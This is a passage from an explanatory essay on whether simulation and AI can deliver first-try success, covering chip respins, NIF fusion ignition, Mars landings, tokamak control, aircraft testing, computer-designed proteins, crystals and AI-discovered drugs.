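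- **Emulation** loads the design onto reprogrammable hardware, so that engineers can try the real software on it.
- **Timing analysis** adds up the delays along each path to check that signals arrive before the next tick of the clock.

Simulation covers only a tiny share of the possible cases. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Formal verification can cover every input, but it becomes impractical for large designs, and somebody has to think of the property to prove.

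Chip designers have less trouble with the physics, because factories make test transistors, measure them, and supply simulation models calibrated to the results. A new chip is therefore a new arrangement of parts that the factory has already measured.

### How often the first chip works

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group regularly ask engineers whether their projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first version from the factory was functionally correct and manufacturable. If it wasn't, the company has to change the design and make the chip again, which engineers call a respin.

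Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical share of chip designs that work the first time they are made at about 30%. The share was 24% in the 2022 survey and 14% in 2024, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, reports that it has fallen to 5%.

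The fall may be smaller than these figures suggest. The summary of Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a sample of 320 people working on chips of this kind, so 5% is only about 16 people, and sampling error alone allows anything from about 3% to 8%. Many of the 320 worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to design. Siemens EDA also changed how it recruited people in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. It has a commercial interest in the result, since companies that worry about respins buy more verification tools. But it reported fairly stable rates for most of the past twenty years, and it recruited people in the same way for the 2024 and 2026 surveys. Success on the first try is probably rare for complex chips and becoming rarer.

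A chip that needs a respin is often still usable. Intel sold its first Pentium processors in 1993 with a few entries missing from a table used for division. By Intel's estimate, the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, and most customers would never have noticed it. Intel still set aside $475 million to replace the chips. Engineers can work around many faults in software without a respin. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. This can be sensible because real chips run software much faster than an emulator does and so expose the remaining errors sooner.

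Logic faults were the most common cause of respins in the 2022 survey, ahead of analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. The Synopsys executive said that 70% of respins involved design errors arising from changes to the specification. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that the hardest failures now come from interactions between parts that each passed their own checks. For example, one block might switch off to save power while another is waiting for its reply.

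These causes support the view that better thinking could replace experiments. The code for both blocks is available before manufacture, so a capable enough AI could find the conflict without measuring anything. Today's tools haven't achieved this. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants already use AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. Faults in analog circuits and manufacturing yield are harder to remove by reasoning alone, because they depend on what happens in the factory.

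### The National Ignition Campaign

Laser fusion designers had much less reliable physics to start from. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California aims 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The heated cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a capsule about two millimetres across. The rest of the capsule's shell flies inward and compresses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, until they fuse. NIF defines ignition as fusion releasing more energy than the lasers delivered.

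The implosion has to be extremely even. The shell travels inward by about a millimetre, and the hot centre of the compressed fuel has a radius of roughly 0.03 millimetres. If one side moves 1% faster than the other, it gets about 0.01 millimetres ahead, a third of that radius.

The US government set up the National Ignition Campaign in 2005 to prepare the experiments and, if possible, achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. NIF was finished in 2009, but according to the campaign's own history, *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, installing and testing equipment took about half of the next three years. Experiments with frozen layers of fusion fuel began in 2011.

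The designers relied on simulation codes from one of the best-funded simulation programmes in the world, which the United States had expanded after it stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. The codes predicted that the targets would ignite, or at least that the helium nuclei produced by fusion would noticeably heat the fuel, but neither happened. The Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) found that the laser and its instruments had performed very well, but the targets had not behaved as the codes predicted. On a scale that combines yield with compression, the targets reached a tenth of the level required for a yield of one megajoule. The reviewers thought the codes were "of limited utility in choosing the next set of experiments".

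They identified several errors:

- **X-rays.** To match the measured timing of the implosion, researchers had to adjust the simulated X-rays by as much as 60%. Better data on how the capsule material behaves under pressure reduced the correction to about 20%.
- **Mixing.** Shell material began to contaminate the fuel and reduce the yield at implosion speeds above 300 kilometres per second. The design called for 370.
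- **Asymmetry.** Neutron measurements suggested that the compressed fuel was denser at the poles.

The campaign ended without ignition. An official told Physics Today that the campaign's schedule had assumed the codes would be a good guide (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, 2012).

Calibration did not solve the problem. Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012), in *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, tuned the simulated X-rays until the capsule imploded at the right speed and time, and included the measured roughness of each capsule. The simulations then matched most of the other measurements, but the real yields were still five to ten times lower than predicted. Checking only the speed and timing would not have revealed this error.

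One of the missing causes was a thin plastic membrane, called the tent, that holds the capsule in place. Clark and colleagues had represented it as a slight thickening of the shell, and their simulations suggested it had little effect. Later experiments showed that it disturbed the implosion far more than expected. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a later analysis of a March 2012 shot, in which the tent alone reduced the simulated yield 15-fold.

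*New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that simulations of that shot came much closer to the measured yield once they included the newly discovered effects. A simulation of a perfectly symmetrical implosion gave 125 times the measured yield, the best earlier two-dimensional simulation gave 15 times, and the new three-dimensional simulation gave 1.5 times.

A superintelligence might have avoided some of these errors. The effect of the tent followed from known physics, and people missed it partly because they didn't have enough computing power to simulate everything in detail. The behaviour of the capsule material at extreme pressure was less certain, and predicting it better would have required either measurements or very accurate quantum calculations. An AI could also have chosen a design that tolerated more error from the start.

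### From failure to ignition

NIF's researchers moved to more forgiving designs over the next ten years, while the facility carried out about ten full-scale experiments a year. Kustowski and colleagues list the main steps:

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Laser pulse reshaped for a more stable implosion | Fusion products noticeably heat the fuel |
| 2017 | Diamond capsules, less gas in the cylinder, shorter pulses | The same, with better symmetry |
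| Late 2020 | Larger capsules | Fusion becomes the main source of heat in the fuel |
| August 2021 | Further improvements to the cylinder and capsule | 1.35 megajoules from a 1.9-megajoule laser pulse |
| December 2022 | More laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule | 3.15 megajoules from a 2.05-megajoule pulse |

The December 2022 shot was the first to achieve ignition, and researchers had forecast it by combining simulations with past results. The forecast depended on an earlier disappointment. After the August 2021 shot, NIF repeated the same design several times, and the results varied widely because no two capsules or laser pulses were identical. The forecasters used this variation in four steps:

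1. They trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations, so that it could quickly predict a shot's result from eight quantities, such as asymmetry and mixing.
2. They used the network to infer which values of those quantities would explain each of the repeated shots. This took about a million predictions, far too many for the original code.
3. They adapted the network to the new design with a few dozen new simulations.
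4. They applied the variation seen in the old shots to the new design and counted how often it ignited.

Published figures for the forecast differ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which runs NIF, says its leaders saw a probability of just over 50% a few days before the shot. Kustowski and colleagues give 48%. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives more than 70%, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports the exact figure as 74%. One successful shot can't show which figure was best calibrated. Later shots with the same laser energy also agreed with the model's predictions, which is more persuasive evidence.

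The method worked for a modest change to a design that NIF had already fired several times. It could not have produced the same forecast in 2010, when there were no such shots to learn from. Manufacturing also still limits the method. In April 2025 a target produced a record 8.6 megajoules, although an earlier shot with the same design had produced 5. LLNL (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. The laboratory has since built an AI design assistant that turned a hand drawing of a capsule into thousands of simulations and a new target design. The assistant saves designers time, but they still need to fire a shot to test each design.

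### Curiosity's landing on Mars

In August 2012, a few weeks before the ignition campaign ended, NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars using a landing system that nobody had used before. A heat shield slowed the spacecraft from nearly 6 kilometres per second, and a parachute opened at almost twice the speed of sound. A platform with eight rocket engines then lowered the 900-kilogram rover to the ground on cords, cut them and flew away.

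NASA couldn't test the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is more than two and a half times as strong and the air is about a hundred times as dense. Engineers ran thousands of simulated landings instead, each with different winds, air densities and equipment errors. The simulations relied on a long series of physical tests of the parts:

- The parachute opened in the world's largest wind tunnel. The tunnel was too slow to reproduce its supersonic opening on Mars, but NASA had tested parachutes of the same type at high altitude for the Viking landers in 1972.
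- Samples of the heat shield went into jets of extremely hot gas. The first material chosen failed in 2007, and NASA replaced it.
- The landing radar flew on a helicopter and a diving jet aircraft.
- The engines fired on test stands, and the rover's wheels and suspension went through touchdown tests.

The heat shield is the clearest sign that simulation would not have been enough. Engineers had chosen the original material with the help of the usual models, but replaced it after the test. The landing system then worked on its first attempt, setting the rover down about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of a target zone 20 kilometres long. One of the rover's two wind sensors was damaged during the landing, probably by flying pebbles. A similar system landed Perseverance in 2021.

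Feedback made the job much easier. The spacecraft measured its own deceleration and steered to correct its path. Near the ground, its radar measured height and speed. The engineers therefore needed a reasonable range for the wind on landing day, but not a forecast.

Feedback can also fail. In 2016 the European lander Schiaparelli swung more violently under its parachute than its designers had predicted, and a rotation sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The software used that reading to calculate that the lander was already below ground, so it released the parachute and soon shut off the engines. The lander fell from almost 4 kilometres. It had the sensors and control system it needed, but its designers had simulated too narrow a range of motion.

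NASA understood even the successful parachute less well than it had thought. Two larger experimental parachutes tore apart in supersonic tests in 2014 and 2015, at loads below those they had survived in slower tests. NASA then used small rockets to test three more parachutes at supersonic speed. The first was a near copy of Curiosity's, and the other two had the strengthened design that Perseverance later used.

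### Controlling a plasma with a simulator-trained network

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to contain plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, then ran it on the machine with no further adjustment (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022).

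The controller worked in a test that included moving and stretching the plasma, keeping the plasma's boundary an average of 0.75 centimetres from its target, where 2 centimetres would have been acceptable. Controllers trained in the same way produced several other shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

The simulator left out a lot of physics, including how heat moves through the plasma. To compensate, Degrave and colleagues randomised the plasma's pressure, resistance and distribution of current within ranges seen in earlier TCV experiments. They also copied the delays and noise of TCV's sensors, and ended any training run that reached conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. TCV's power supplies sometimes stuck at zero current, so the team trained the network to avoid this.

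The network sent new commands 10,000 times per second. In the least stable plasma, a small vertical displacement grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second, so between two commands it grew by a factor of

exp(1,400 / 10,000) ≈ 1.15.

The controller only had to predict the plasma well enough to correct a 15% change, but a NIF capsule implodes too quickly for this kind of correction.

A larger tokamak in California, DIII-D, gave a similar result. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) report in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* that simulator-trained controllers reached their targets from the first discharge. Errors were larger outside the training conditions. With stronger heating than in the reference case, one controller kept the plasma centred but let its edge move much closer to the wall.

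Shutting a plasma down safely is harder to simulate. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 311 past shutdowns, only five of which involved the demanding type of plasma they wanted to control. Some early attempts ended in a sudden loss of the plasma. The researchers fixed an old software fault. They also found that small positioning errors could make the plasma unstable, so they added such errors to the training. Later shots had similar errors but were less unstable. The researchers then raised the plasma current by 20%, to a level at which they had no shutdown data for this type of plasma, and predicted its behaviour before the shots. Both attempts succeeded. Even a step this size can be risky. On another tokamak, JET, raising the current by about 15% had increased the share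 of shots that ended in disruption from about 20% to 50%.

Engineers still don't trust a neural network to keep the machine safe. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for TCV in which a network proposes the coil currents, while conventional controllers operate the coils and enforce the limits.

### How aircraft makers divide the work

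Aircraft makers have had decades to learn which tests simulation can replace. They use simulation most to shape the wing for cruising flight, when air flows smoothly over its surface. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. The 787 still needed more than 15,000 hours in wind tunnels. Much of this testing is for conditions such as flight close to a stall with the flaps down, where turbulence makes simulation computationally demanding or unreliable.

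Flight tests then check both the simulations and the tunnel data. Wang, Pau and colleagues note that flight simulators and control systems rely mainly on aerodynamic models fitted to flight-test data rather than simulated airflow. The 787 spent about 20 months in flight testing before regulators approved it.

Wing tests show how accurately engineers can predict the strength of a familiar type of structure. Regulators require an airliner's wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 1995, Boeing bent a 777 wing until it broke at 1.54 times that load. An Airbus A380 wing broke at 1.45 times in 2006, about 3% short of the requirement, and Airbus had to reinforce it. Either aircraft would have flown safely with the wing as tested, because the safety margin was more than ten times larger than the error.

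Predictions were less accurate for the newer structure of the Boeing 787, the first large airliner made mostly of carbon-fibre composites. In 2009 a ground test damaged the joint between the wing and body at loads that Boeing's models had predicted the joint would withstand. The repair delayed the first flight by about six months.

### The arithmetic of many parts

A machine with many new parts can easily fail even if its designers are right about almost all of them. Suppose it has 50 new parts, each of which has a 95% chance of behaving as predicted, and one bad part is enough to ruin it. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that every part works is

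0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

At 99% per part, the chance rises to 61%. For a 90% chance of first-try success, each part has to be about 99.8% reliable.

Designers can improve these odds by reusing parts. If 45 of the 50 parts are familiar and 99.9% reliable, and five are new and 95% reliable, the machine works 74% of the time. Testing parts separately helps about as much. If all 50 are new, but engineers find and fix nine out of ten bad ones before assembly, each part becomes 99.5% reliable and the machine works 78% of the time. Spare copies protect against wear and manufacturing defects, but not against design errors, which every copy shares.

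Interactions between parts make the odds worse. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unforeseen conflict, the chance of no conflicts is 29%, even if every part works on its own. This may be one reason chips so often need respins, since they contain many circuits that affect one another.

Real errors are often related. When ten parts depend on the same assumption, a mistake in it can spoil all of them, but a designer who gets it right removes a risk from each part.

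### What makes first-try success likely

These machines differ in how much their designers could rely on tested parts, known operating conditions, safety margins and feedback:

| Design | Tested parts | Known conditions | Margin for error | Feedback | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex chip | Yes | Mostly | Large for voltages, none for logic | Some software fixes | Usually needs a respin |
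| NIF target, 2011–12 | Partly | No | Small | None | No ignition |
| Curiosity's landing system | Yes | Mostly | Large | Yes | Landed safely |
| TCV plasma controller | Yes, an existing machine | Yes | Moderate | 10,000 times per second | Hit its targets |
| New airliner | Mostly | Yes | Large | Pilot and flight controls | Usually flies safely |

The successes had all four features to some degree, and the NIF targets had the least of each. Five well-known cases are too few to show which feature matters most, but the reasons for the failures fit the same pattern. The NIF targets failed because of conditions that nobody had measured, Schiaparelli because its motion exceeded the range its designers had allowed for, and the 787's joint because the structure was unfamiliar.

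Chips fit this pattern less well, because they are built from well-tested parts and still usually need a second version. They have no margin for a logical mistake, but a company can afford to fix one and make the chip again. NASA had one chance to land a rover that had cost about $2.5 billion, so it paid for years of extra checking. The low success rate for chips therefore partly reflects how much checking companies are willing to pay for, and it probably understates what engineers could achieve with only one attempt.

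An AI could do much of that extra checking in software and choose designs with wide margins and good feedback. It would still need physical tests of parts and measurements of conditions, unless someone had already done them. But it wouldn't necessarily have to build the whole machine. Curiosity's engineers tested a parachute, a radar and a heat shield separately, and tests like these can run at the same time.

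## Proteins, drugs and materials designed by computer

Designed molecules are easier to test than Mars landers or fusion targets. A company can order thirty designed proteins at once and learn within weeks which work, so researchers have measured success rates over hundreds of designs. The rates depend mainly on what counts as working. With the best methods, a quarter or more of designed proteins stick to their intended target, but fewer than one in ten drugs that enter human trials reach the market.

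### Designing a protein that sticks to a target

Many medicines work by sticking to one particular protein. Several arthritis drugs, for example, are antibodies that stick to TNFα, a protein that promotes inflammation, and stop it from acting on cells. Protein designers call a protein that sticks to a chosen target a binder. They usually make a new one in four steps:

1. **Generate a shape.** A neural network proposes a path for the protein's backbone that fits against a chosen patch of the target.
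2. **Choose a sequence.** Another network picks amino acids that are likely to fold into that shape.
3. **Filter by predicted structure.** A structure predictor such as AlphaFold receives the sequences of the binder and the target. The designer keeps the designs for which it confidently predicts the intended fit.
4. **Make and test.** A laboratory orders DNA that encodes each design, uses it to produce the protein, and measures whether the protein sticks to the target.

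*One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) presented BindCraft, a free program that generates a protein's shape and sequence together. According to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft starts from a random sequence, uses AlphaFold 2 to predict how that protein would sit against the target, and works backwards through the network to find changes that would make the prediction more confident. Because this is a gradient-based search inside a learned model, it can find sequences that AlphaFold overrates. BindCraft therefore redesigns much of the protein with a separate network, then checks the result with a version of AlphaFold that was not used in the search.

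Biochemists describe how tightly a binder holds by its dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration of binder that occupies half of the target molecules:

share occupied = concentration / (concentration + K_D)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), a binder with a K_D of 4 nM occupies 71% of its target, and one with a K_D of 1,000 nM occupies only 1%. Laboratories often count both as hits, so a design could pass even if its binding energy fell 3 kcal/mol short, which at room temperature would raise its K_D from 4 nM to about 640 nM.

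### How many designed binders work

Before deep learning, designers scored candidates with approximate energy formulas. Their success rates were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Laboratories therefore made tens of thousands of designs and sorted them in yeast cells. In *Behind the Paper*, BindCraft's developers recall that this was slow and that designs that worked in the yeast often failed outside it. At first, none of the team believed the result of BindCraft's first laboratory test, in which seven out of nine designs bound.

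Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports results for Chai-2, a model that also designs antibodies. Antibodies are harder to design than small proteins because they bind with flexible loops. The company chose 52 targets that had no known antibody structures and tried each one once, without using the results to improve the designs.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave AI agents running on two of Anthropic's models a 16,000-word guide to running a design project and left the design decisions to them. The guide named the targets but not where or how to bind them. In sessions of 24 to 48 hours, the agents installed free design programs, chose the binding sites and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured them without knowing which model had designed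 each one or how that model had ranked it.

The table shows these results. The BindCraft row totals the results for individual targets in *Bindcraft*, a guide to the program by the software company Tamarind Bio.

| Designer | Kind of binder | Designs tested per target | Designs that bound | Targets with a binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BindCraft (2025) | Small proteins | 6 to 53 | 60 of 156 (38%) | 12 of 12 |
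| Chai-2 (2025) | Small proteins | 20 to 25 | 75 of 111 (68%) | 5 of 5 |
| Chai-2 (2025) | Antibody fragments | Up to 20 of each type | 109 of 701 (16%) | 26 of 52 |
| Claude agents (2026) | Small proteins | 30 to 150 | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 14 of 15 |

Other systems did about as well. *Latent-X* (2025) reports success rates of 10 to 64% for small proteins, and *BoltzGen* produced nanomolar binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets, with at most 15 designs per target.

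The table doesn't rank the methods, because they were tested on different targets and with different definitions of a hit. Shanehsazzadeh counted a design as a failure if the laboratory couldn't produce the protein. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports a hit rate of 44% for one set of antibody fragments, but that rate covers only the nine fragments the laboratory could produce, four of which were hits.

Shanehsazzadeh's agents designed binders for RBX1, part of the machinery that cells use to dispose of proteins. Of their 90 designs, 28 bound, compared with 9 of the 245 entries in an earlier open competition. The agents' best design had a K_D of 3.9 nM, compared with 45 nM for the competition's winner when the same laboratory measured both together. However, the agents had the competition's results in their reading material. They did much worse than BindCraft on BBF-14, an artificial protein with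 no natural relatives. Only 3 of their 90 designs bound it, all weakly, while 6 of BindCraft's 11 designs bound.

Failed designs tend to cluster on the same targets. If every Chai-2 antibody design had a 16% chance of binding, about nine in ten targets would have yielded at least one hit. Only half did, so some targets must be much harder than others, and more designs of the same kind might not have helped with those.

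The simulation was also a poor predictor of which targets would fail. None of the agents' 90 designs bound maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein for which other researchers have made binders. The structure predictors' typical confidence score was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the three least successful targets, and only 0.72 for VEGF-A, a protein that makes blood vessels grow. Yet 54 of 90 designs bound VEGF-A. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that only an experiment can show which targets a project has succeeded on.

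These programs are also less reliable on tasks unlike those they were built for. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used BindCraft to design short chains of amino acids instead of small proteins. BindCraft produced working binders for two cancer-related sites but none for the PD-1/PD-L1 pair, which many cancer drugs target.

### Why enzymes are harder

Some medicines only need to bind to their target. Pacesa and colleagues designed a protein that covers part of a birch pollen allergen, and in samples from patients it reduced the binding of the antibodies that cause the allergy. But Shanehsazzadeh tested only whether the agents' designs bound to their targets, not whether they had a useful effect.

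An enzyme has to hold a molecule, speed up a chemical change and release the product. The atoms that carry out the reaction must sit within a few hundredths of a nanometre of the right place. They must also suit every stage of the reaction, including arrangements that last less than a trillionth of a second. The structures in the Protein Data Bank mostly show the long-lived stages.

Biochemists compare enzymes by catalytic efficiency, which measures how quickly an enzyme converts a starting material when that material is scarce. A typical natural enzyme has an efficiency of about 100,000 per molar per second, and the best exceed 100 million. In 2008, the first enzymes designed for a simple test reaction, the Kemp elimination, had efficiencies between 6 and 160. Researchers then improved them through rounds of mutation and testing.

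By 2025 the gap had narrowed. Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues designed an enzyme for the Kemp elimination with an efficiency of 12,700, and a further computed change raised it above 100,000. Anna Lauko, David Baker and colleagues designed enzymes that cut ester bonds, a reaction with several stages, with efficiencies of up to 220,000. Both teams used computation and modest numbers of laboratory tests, without the usual rounds of random mutation. However, the Kemp elimination is unusually easy, and Lauko and colleagues used esters that break readily. Industrial enzymes often have to break tougher bonds and keep working for days in hot or dirty liquid.

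### Crystals that should exist

Designers of new solid materials usually begin by asking whether a proposed crystal would be stable. A crystal can pass this test only if its atoms couldn't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB, with an energy 0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom below that of the separate elements, and someone proposes a new compound, A₂B. Its atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with an average energy of

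(2 × −0.60 + 1 × 0) / 3 = −0.40 eV per atom.

The screening program predicts that A₂B is stable if density functional theory (DFT) gives it an energy of −0.43 eV per atom, but that it will tend to split up if the result is −0.38. DFT databases can differ by about as much as these margins, so close cases are uncertain.

Even with the correct energy, a designer can misjudge whether a material will last or can be made. Diamond fails the test by about 0.03 eV per atom because graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last almost indefinitely. Some crystals that pass can't be made in practice because their ingredients form something else first.

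In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this test on a very large scale. Their system, GNoME, proposed crystals, predicted their energies with a neural network, checked the promising ones with DFT, and trained on the results. It found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials, and about 381,000 of these remained stable when compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. These matches show that GNoME could predict real crystals, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that were new, believable and useful.

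Researchers used the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, to try to make such predicted materials. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software compared the measurements with the predicted crystals and chose a new recipe if the first one failed. In November 2023 the laboratory's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

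Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop disputed this in 2024. They reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. The prediction might put two metals in alternating positions, for example, when in the real crystal they share those positions at random. The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied that the main aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do, and accepted that a human could analyse the data more carefully.

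Disorder is common because heat favours it. When two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the free energy, which decides what forms at a given temperature, falls by up to

kT × ln 2 ≈ 0.076 eV per shared position

at 1,000°C, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. This is more than twice the margin of 0.03 eV per atom in the example above. Stability screening usually leaves it out, because it treats each crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. The physics is well known, so a better program could include it, though at the cost of many more calculations for each crystal.

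Results from 2025 are more directly about useful properties, but they cover very few materials. Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals to meet a stated requirement. Its developers asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, made one of the proposed crystals, and measured 169 gigapascals, a reasonable match for a first attempt. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the product was a disordered compound that chemists had first reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

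Researchers led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used another program, SCIGEN, to generate more than 10 million candidate materials with atomic patterns that can produce unusual magnetism. About a million passed a stability screen, and the researchers simulated 26,000 of those in detail. They then made two new compounds. The compounds' magnetic behaviour largely agreed with the predictions, but two results are almost no evidence of how the other candidates would turn out.

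Researchers still rely heavily on measurement when the goal is performance in a device. In 2025 another MIT group used an AI system called CRESt to look for a better fuel-cell catalyst. It explored more than 900 compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests over three months. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. CRESt chose the experiments well, but they were still necessary because a catalyst's performance depends on its surface, its impurities and how the manufacturer deposits it, which a calculation for a perfect crystal leaves out.

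Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion about science in general in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They recommend using simulations to decide what to test, but not as equal substitutes for experiments.

### From a molecule that binds to a medicine that works

A drug can bind its target tightly and still fail. The gut may not absorb it, the liver may destroy it, or it may bind something it shouldn't. Researchers usually look for such problems in animals first, but a drug designed for a human protein may not bind the animal's version. Shanehsazzadeh's agents designed binders for PD-L1, and of the 36 tested on the mouse version of the protein, only 2 bound it, both weakly. Tests in ordinary mice would therefore reveal little about what most of them do to a patient.

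The target may also turn out to matter little for the disease. The company BenevolentAI used AI to choose the targets for BEN-2293, an eczema ointment. In a 2023 trial the ointment was safe, but it reduced itching and inflammation no better than a placebo.

Human trials have three main phases. Phase I checks safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for AI-discovered drugs. They found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few to establish a Phase II success rate, but the pattern makes sense. AI already helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, whereas success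 in Phase II depends more on whether researchers have understood the disease.

Better molecules alone therefore have a limited effect. Between 2011 and 2020, about 52% of drugs passed Phase I, 29% passed Phase II, 58% passed Phase III and 91% of the remainder won approval. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 8%. If AI raised the Phase I rate to 88% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would be

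0.88 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 13%.

#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is further along in development than any other drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. According to Drug Target Review, Insilico Medicine found and designed the drug with two linked AI systems, one for biology and one for chemistry. The drug targets TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring. No approved drug for the disease acts on this enzyme.

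The Phase IIa trial included 71 patients. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that 17 received a placebo and 18 received each of three dosing schedules. The researchers measured how much air the patients could force out in one breath. After 12 weeks, this volume had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to McTiernan's *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (2026).

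This is encouraging, because patients with the disease normally get worse. But the groups were small. The published 95% confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the high dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 millilitres for the placebo, so the real benefit over placebo could be anything from about −10 to +250 millilitres, and chance could still explain the difference. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and it succeeded.

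Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the Phase III trial had received a dose. McTiernan reports that the trial will follow 320 patients in China for 52 weeks each. The company therefore can't have complete results before September 2027. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to selecting the molecule for further development, which it did by early 2021. Most of the time since then has gone into preparing and running trials.

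#### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by the drug company Takeda, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it partly with physics-based simulations of how tightly candidate molecules bind to TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation. In a Phase III trial, 36.5% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the difference to zasocitinib being more selective and blocking the inflammatory signal for longer. She led the trial, so she has a stake in the result, but a head-to-head comparison is a demanding test.

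The application for approval relies on Phase III trials with nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the US regulator's decision.

Zasocitinib's designers had a big advantage over rentosertib's because genetic studies, and later the trials of deucravacitinib, had shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis. They still had to make a better molecule for that target, which is the part of the work that simulation does well. Rentosertib's Phase III trial has to test whether blocking its target helps patients, as well as testing the drug itself.

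An AI could shorten this process by choosing better targets, and it might learn more from existing genetic and medical records than people have. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that such records show correlations, which may not reveal what would happen if a doctor intervened. Trials also need volunteers, and fewer patients are suitable when a treatment is designed for a narrower group.

### Why the success rates differ

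Designed binders succeed most often because binding is a local property and data on it are plentiful. Whether two proteins stick together depends mostly on a few dozen amino acids where they touch, and the Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures, with many such contacts. Crystal stability is also fairly local, and DFT can supply millions of examples, but there is no comparable collection of failed synthesis recipes. A medicine's effect depends on the whole body, and US regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year, so a model has few fully successful drugs to train on.

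Higher success rates have greatly reduced the number of experiments. To have a 90% chance of at least one hit, a designer needs to test

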